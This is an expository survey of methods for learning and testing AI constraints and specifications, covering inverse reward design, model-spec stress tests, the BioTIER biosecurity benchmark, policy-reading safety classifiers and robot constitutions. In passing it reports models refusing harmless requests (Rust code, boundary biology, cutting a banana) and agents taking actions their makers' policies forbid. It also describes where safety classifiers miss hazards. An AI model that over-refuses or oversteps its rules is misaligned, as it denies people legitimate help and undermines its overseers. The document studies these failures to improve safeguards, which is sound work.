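Designers would like to know when they have enough demonstrations. Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, let them choose a confidence level, such as 90%, and aim to learn a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability. The method estimates the share of people who would judge a path safe and uses a cautious value from the range of plausible shares. If nine people have all judged a path safe and we assumed nothing beforehand, we can be 90% confident that at least 79% of people would agree. After 99 such judgments, the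 figure is 98%. More evidence therefore loosens the constraint without lowering the confidence. (In the actual method, a neural network derives the equivalent of these counts by comparing the path with the demonstrations.)

If the best policy under this constraint earns too little reward, the designers must collect more demonstrations or accept less confidence. In a simulated walking task with 150 demonstrations, raising the confidence from 30% to 90% reduced both violations and rewards. With confidence fixed at 80%, rewards rose as demonstrations increased from 100 to 300.

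Subramanian and colleagues support the confidence levels by showing that, at 70% confidence, policies broke the constraint in fewer than 30% of runs in four of five simulated robot tasks. But the confidence level is the chance that the learned constraint is strict enough, not the share of runs that will satisfy the true constraint. At 70% confidence, there is a 30% chance that the learned constraint is too loose, and a policy trained on it might then break the true one in every run. The confidence level also covers only the uncertainty from having few demonstrations. If every expert makes the same dangerous mistake, more demonstrations will raise the calculated confidence that the mistake is safe.

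Choosing demonstrations well can matter more than having many, as the roadworks example suggests. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) uses a statistical model to sample many constraints that fit the data so far, then uses the samples to find which new demonstrations would be most informative.

### Treating the written specification as evidence

A specification is also a kind of behavior, since somebody chose to write it. The parents' note in the first section doesn't mention sesame. If the family often eats hummus, the babysitter can take the omission as a sign that sesame is fine, but can't infer anything from it if there has never been any sesame in the house.

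*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this reasoning to robots. In its example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer tests the reward function on maps with dirt and grass, but the robot later encounters lava, which the designer never considered. A robot that optimizes the reward function as written may drive straight through the lava.

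They treat the written function as evidence about the true one. A designer is more likely to write a function w̃ if it leads to good behavior in the environment the designer had in mind:

P(w̃ | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V).

Here V is the true reward that a robot following w̃ would earn in that environment, and β reflects how competent the designer is. Since the test maps contain no lava, V is the same whether lava is harmless or deadly. The written function therefore leaves the robot as uncertain about lava as it was before.

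The robot also has to choose actions under this uncertainty. Suppose crossing one lava cell avoids a detour that would lower its reward by 0.4, and the robot considers values of −5, 0 and +5 for lava equally likely. The average is 0, so a robot that maximizes expected reward takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst plausible value, −5, so it goes around.

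In simulations, this robot entered lava less often than the literal one, even when it had no category for lava and observed each cell only as 50 numbers. Both robots did worse when the written function relied on a classifier that sorted cells into dirt, grass and target. The classifier could mistake lava for the target, which misled the literal robot. The other robot's task became harder because it had to infer from behavior planned on the classified terrain, and a cell's class isn't a weighted sum of its 50 numbers. The designer was also simulated, so the results don't show how well the model describes people's mistakes.

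The method can't repair every omission. If the test maps had contained lava and the designer had still forgotten to penalize it, the robot would have taken the missing penalty as evidence that lava is harmless. The model also treats the designer's errors as random, while real designers may have consistent blind spots, and it covers only rewards that are weighted sums of known features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) relaxes this last restriction by requiring only the written reward to have that form.

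Planning for the worst case also makes the forbidden set too broad when the designer omits something, because the robot avoids everything new. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that it would avoid an unexpected pot of gold just as it avoids lava. They suggest having the robot ask the designer which unfamiliar things to avoid before choosing a path.

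## Testing written rules for gaps and contradictions

Rules in ordinary language are harder to check than formulas. A program can prove that a formal specification is unrealizable or that one of its conditions has no effect, but it cannot do this for a principle such as "assume best intentions". AI companies nevertheless use long documents of such principles, called *model specifications* or constitutions, to train their models and judge the models' answers.

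Besides omissions and overly broad rules, these documents can contain contradictions. If the principles together forbid every possible response to a request, including a refusal, no model can follow them all, just as no controller could satisfy the rules for the lift.

### Setting two principles against each other

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for such requests automatically. (This is not the Zhang who wrote *FalseReject*.) They began with 3,307 values that earlier researchers had identified in conversations with Claude, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, a language model wrote a request that forces a chatbot to favor one value over the other, then two more versions in which the user already favors one of the two values. In one request, a user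 wants a paragraph without caveats promising a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs. After discarding refusals and unfinished attempts, the team had more than 410,000 requests.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible answers, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favors it), and the software matched each model's answer to a point on this scale. The disagreement score is the larger of two standard deviations of these points, one for each value.

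If five models score 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1, for example, the standard deviation is about 1.96. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold for high disagreement at 1.5, which requires at least two models to score 3 or more points apart. In a subset of 300,000 varied requests, more than 70,000 produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

### From disagreement to a faulty rule

The method assumes that models get consistent feedback in training when the rules are clear, but can come to answer differently when the rules are ambiguous, contradictory or don't cover a case. To test this, Zhang and colleagues compared five OpenAI models' answers with OpenAI's Model Spec, the only detailed public specification they could find. Three other models judged each answer with the whole document in front of them. An answer failed if most judges found it non-compliant or couldn't tell.

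| Sample of 1,000 requests | All five answers pass | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

All five answers failed on 9.7% of the requests where the OpenAI models disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they disagreed least.

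The last column matters most for finding contradictions. If five models answer in different ways and the judges reject every answer, there may be no acceptable answer. Zhang and colleagues read some of these cases and found contradictions. In one case, a user asked for information that could be dangerous but also had plausible research uses. Answering violated the safety principles, and refusing violated "assume best intentions".

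Most of the increase, however, came from failures in general becoming more common, which would also happen if the requests were harder rather than the rules faulty. Among requests where at least one answer failed, all five failed 4.6% of the time in the random sample (1.1/23.9) and 6.2% of the time in the sample with high disagreement among OpenAI's models (5.1/82.1). This small difference could be chance, since the random sample contained only about 11 requests on which all five failed. Still, the share didn't fall, even though more varied answers should make it less likely that all five fail, and this counts in the method's favor.

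The judges also disagreed with each other. Claude 4 Sonnet failed 48% of answers, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed about 36% each. At an average failure rate of 40%, two judges deciding at random would agree 52% of the time (0.4² + 0.6²). The actual average was 72%. Fleiss' kappa expresses this as a share of the distance from chance to perfect agreement:

(0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42.

Some of these disagreements point to a sentence that needs rewriting. One parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied it. The judge o3 passed the answer because nothing in it was false, while Claude 4 Sonnet failed it for leaving out well-established science. Adding a line to the Model Spec on whether deliberate omissions count as inaccurate could settle this.

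Noisy judges make the faults hard to count. When an answer counted as a failure only if most judges objected to it, all five answers failed on 9.7% of the requests with the most disagreement. When one judge's objection was enough, all five failed on 49.4% of those requests.

### Other reasons to disagree

Models can disagree even when the rules are clear. Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet often gave different answers about biology, mainly because Anthropic had added a content classifier to Opus. The classifier blocked a request for a study plan in synthetic biology, for example. In another case, larger models refused a routine request for code using the "unsafe" feature of the programming language Rust, while smaller ones complied. The test had found real over-blocking, but it came from the classifier and the training, so a better specification wouldn't have fixed it.

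Models also break unambiguous rules. *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to* describes a 2026 test of 16 models in scenarios that their makers' usage policies partly prohibit. Every model took forbidden actions, at rates from 2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 79% for Grok 4.3.

Some gaps in a specification are deliberate. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) criticizes Anthropic's constitution for letting the model decide how to balance conflicting principles, which leaves the intended behavior unspecified. Two Claude models that resolve such a conflict differently may both be complying with the constitution.

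Testing successive models against the same rules is one way to separate bad rules from bad training. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* did this for seven models per company. An automated agent put each model through adversarial conversations, and the researchers checked suspected violations against the company's document. The violation rate fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6, and from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2. Better training can't remove a true contradiction in the rules, so most of the earlier violations probably came from the models rather than the text. The researchers couldn't determine from outside what had caused the improvement.

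OpenAI now publishes its own test suite for the Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026) say in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* that the suite measures how well models follow the document, and that OpenAI revises the document when it finds new cases that need rules. A compliance score alone doesn't reveal those cases, because it is calculated on the assumption that the text is correct. Zhang and colleagues point out that *SpecEval* (2025), an earlier automated audit, mainly tests one principle at a time, so it isn't designed to find two that conflict.

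### When every model agrees

The disagreement score is also low when all the models make the same mistake. For instance, every OpenAI model refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues found this case through the judges rather than through disagreement. They consider the refusal a violation because the Model Spec says that no topic is off limits and includes an example in which the model should write a tobacco company's business plan without moralizing. However, one could defend the refusal under the principles on factual accuracy.

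Such cases may be common. If a tenth of all requests had high disagreement and all five answers failed on 5.1% of them, those requests would account for only 0.51 percentage points of the 1.1% all-failure rate in the random sample. The models would then have largely agreed on more than half of the requests where they all failed.

If the specification never mentions a hazard and all the models answer questions about it, the models don't disagree and the judges find no broken rule, so the method misses the gap. It is good at finding contradictions and ambiguities and can find over-breadth, but it is weak on omissions. It is weakest for the most dangerous subjects, because the models that wrote the requests often refused to write about biological or chemical weapons.

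### A benchmark with its own labels

Finding a shared blind spot requires labels that don't depend on the models. For *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) wrote a policy that sorts biology into three sets, then had 15 experts write 542 prompts to match. Models should refuse 249 of the prompts no matter who asks, because the answers could contribute to a catastrophe. They should refuse another 149 from the general public but answer them for verified scientists. They should always answer the remaining 144, which are harmless, though many are close to the boundary. Every prompt needed unanimous approval in expert review.

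The team gave each prompt ten times to 52 models. An answer that contained the substance the user asked for counted as compliance, even if it included warnings, and any other answer counted as a refusal. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused the smallest share of dangerous prompts (5.6%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the largest (96.4%). Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%. Its Youden's J is therefore 0.964 − 0.237 ≈ 0.73, while DeepSeek's can't be above 0.06.

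Among the most dangerous prompts, one theme accounted for 42–45% of those that the four strictest models answered, and most of the 52 models answered every prompt in it. A search for disagreement among the models would probably have missed this theme, because almost all of them treated it the same way. Marshall and colleagues don't name it, for safety reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether every developer overlooked a real hazard or the experts drew the boundary too widely.

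*BioTIER* can thus show where a model's safeguards miss hazards and where they block harmless requests. Sonnet 4.6's needless refusals were mostly about subjects near the boundary, and SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* suggests that defining the boundary more clearly would reduce such errors. But the benchmark can't find mistakes in its own policy. It has no prompts for hazards the policy omits, and it gives models credit for refusing harmless subjects the policy forbids. Each prompt also has a single label for a given user, so contradictions don't show up unless someone compares benchmarks. For example, Weidener and colleagues labeled some toxin prompts differently from similar ones in Wintermute and colleagues' benchmark.

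Marshall and colleagues want developers to agree on a minimum standard, because an attacker can switch to a more permissive model. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts. They concede that a uniform standard could give every model the same gaps, and suggest revising the policy periodically and testing it with varied attacks.

The results can also go out of date quickly. When the team retested four models in July 2026, weeks after the first test, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on dangerous prompts had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%. GPT-5.5's had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's from 80.2% to 68.0%, while Claude Opus 4.8's had barely changed. The rate at which each model answered harmless prompts changed by no more than about two points, so in this test Gemini became stricter on dangerous prompts without refusing many more harmless ones.

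Some developers now report both kinds of error themselves. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the company's model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and answers 81.5% of harmless ones. These figures can't be compared with *BioTIER* scores because they come from different prompts.

### A classifier that reads the rules

Correcting the faulty rules that testing exposed in Fable 5's biology filter meant rewriting them, generating new training data and retraining the classifier. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of language models released in October 2025, avoids the last two steps. The models receive the written policy together with the content and reason about whether the policy forbids it. If an editor adds a first-aid exception to a policy that blocks toxicology, the exception applies the next time a parent asks what to do if a child eats yew berries.

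This also makes a rule change easier to test. An editor can run the old and new policies on 10,000 saved requests and read only those where the decision changed. If there are 60, one person can read them all and check whether the exception lets through anything dangerous. The comparison can catch omissions or overly broad wording that the edit introduced, but not problems that were in both versions.

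The models are far from perfect at applying policies. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model received several policies at once and classified 46.3% of items correctly under all of them. The figure was 43.2% for GPT-5, a much larger general model, and 32.5% for the model that gpt-oss-safeguard was built from. This measure is strict, since a model that was right 93% of the time on each of ten policies would be right on all ten only 48% of the time if its errors were independent. On two public sets of moderation examples, the larger model's F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 82.9% and 79.3%.

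OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform the model. The model outputs its reasoning, which could help an editor find an ambiguous sentence in the policy, but OpenAI warns that this reasoning may describe policies other than the one it was given.

Another product of this kind, the classifier Shieldstral, did worse in an outside test. In LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, its entire policy was a single question, whether content should be refused on biosecurity grounds. Shieldstral tended to score legitimate work as more dangerous than real threats, so no threshold gave good results. A one-sentence policy gives a classifier very few criteria to apply, and a detailed one might have worked better.

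Running a policy-reading model on every item is also slow and expensive. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, the company first uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content about subjects such as biology, and the policy-reading model then reviews only that content. If the first stage catches 95% of dangerous requests and the second recognizes 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%. Editing the policy changes only the second stage, so if a new rule covers a subject the classifiers weren't trained to pick out, those requests won't reach the policy-reading model and the rule will have no effect until someone retrains the classifiers.

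### Amending rules for robots

Language models can also propose the corrections. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind did this for robots in homes and offices. A model suggested a dangerous change to each of a set of photographs taken by robots and people at work, such as adding a chainsaw to a table, and an image generator edited the photograph to match. The first model then wrote good and bad instructions for a robot in that scene, along with rules to prevent the bad ones, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being.

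To amend a rule, a language model works in a loop:

1. It invents a situation in which following the rule leads to a bad result.
2. It rewrites the rule to handle that situation.
3. It repeats both steps until it can't find another such situation.

Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being, which would rule out life-saving surgery by robots. An amended version allows an injury if it minimizes harm.

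Sermanet and colleagues checked the rules by having the model Gemini 1.5 Pro decide whether instructions violated them, then comparing its decisions with human labels. A model with good judgment can hide gaps in the rules by filling them in. The researchers therefore repeated each test after telling the model to treat good as bad while still strictly obeying the rules. In this "adversary" mode, correct decisions have to come mostly from the text of the rules.

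| Rules | Normal | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| 32 rules generated from images | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| Same, after five rounds of amendment | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Same, after ten rounds of amendment | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |

Amendment clearly helped the generated rules, especially in adversary mode, but it made the Three Laws worse, possibly because an exception for "minimizing harm" depends on the reader's idea of harm, which the adversary mode reverses. The loop had no way to catch the decline, because it ends when the model runs out of objections, and the comparison with human labels comes afterwards. Designers could instead keep an amendment only if it doesn't lower the score on a separate set of labeled examples.

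The loop can find rules that are too broad, as it did with surgery, and omissions that the model can come up with. The same family of models wrote the rules, the objections and most of the test questions, so a hazard that none of them came up with could be missing from all three. To reduce this risk, Sermanet and colleagues based some of the test questions on reports from US hospital emergency departments, which recorded about 338,000 injuries in 2023. These reports record what actually hurts people, whether or not anyone had thought to forbid it, but they don't cover dangers that only robots create. On these questions, six rules generated from images raised accuracy from 89.7% to 94.7%, though only 163 of the answers had human labels.

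The method doesn't reliably find contradictions. When assembling a set of rules, the software leaves out any new rule that would create an ethical conflict, but amendments made afterward can introduce new conflicts. Sermanet and colleagues leave detecting these to future work.

They also advise people to review any generated rules before using them. In a live test, their system refused to let someone cut a banana because a rule protected fragile items. A person reading the rules might have anticipated this mistake. But the rules with the highest average score, 84.3%, are about 300,000 characters long, or roughly 50,000 words. Another set scored 82.3% with about 12,500 characters, which a person could read in ten minutes.
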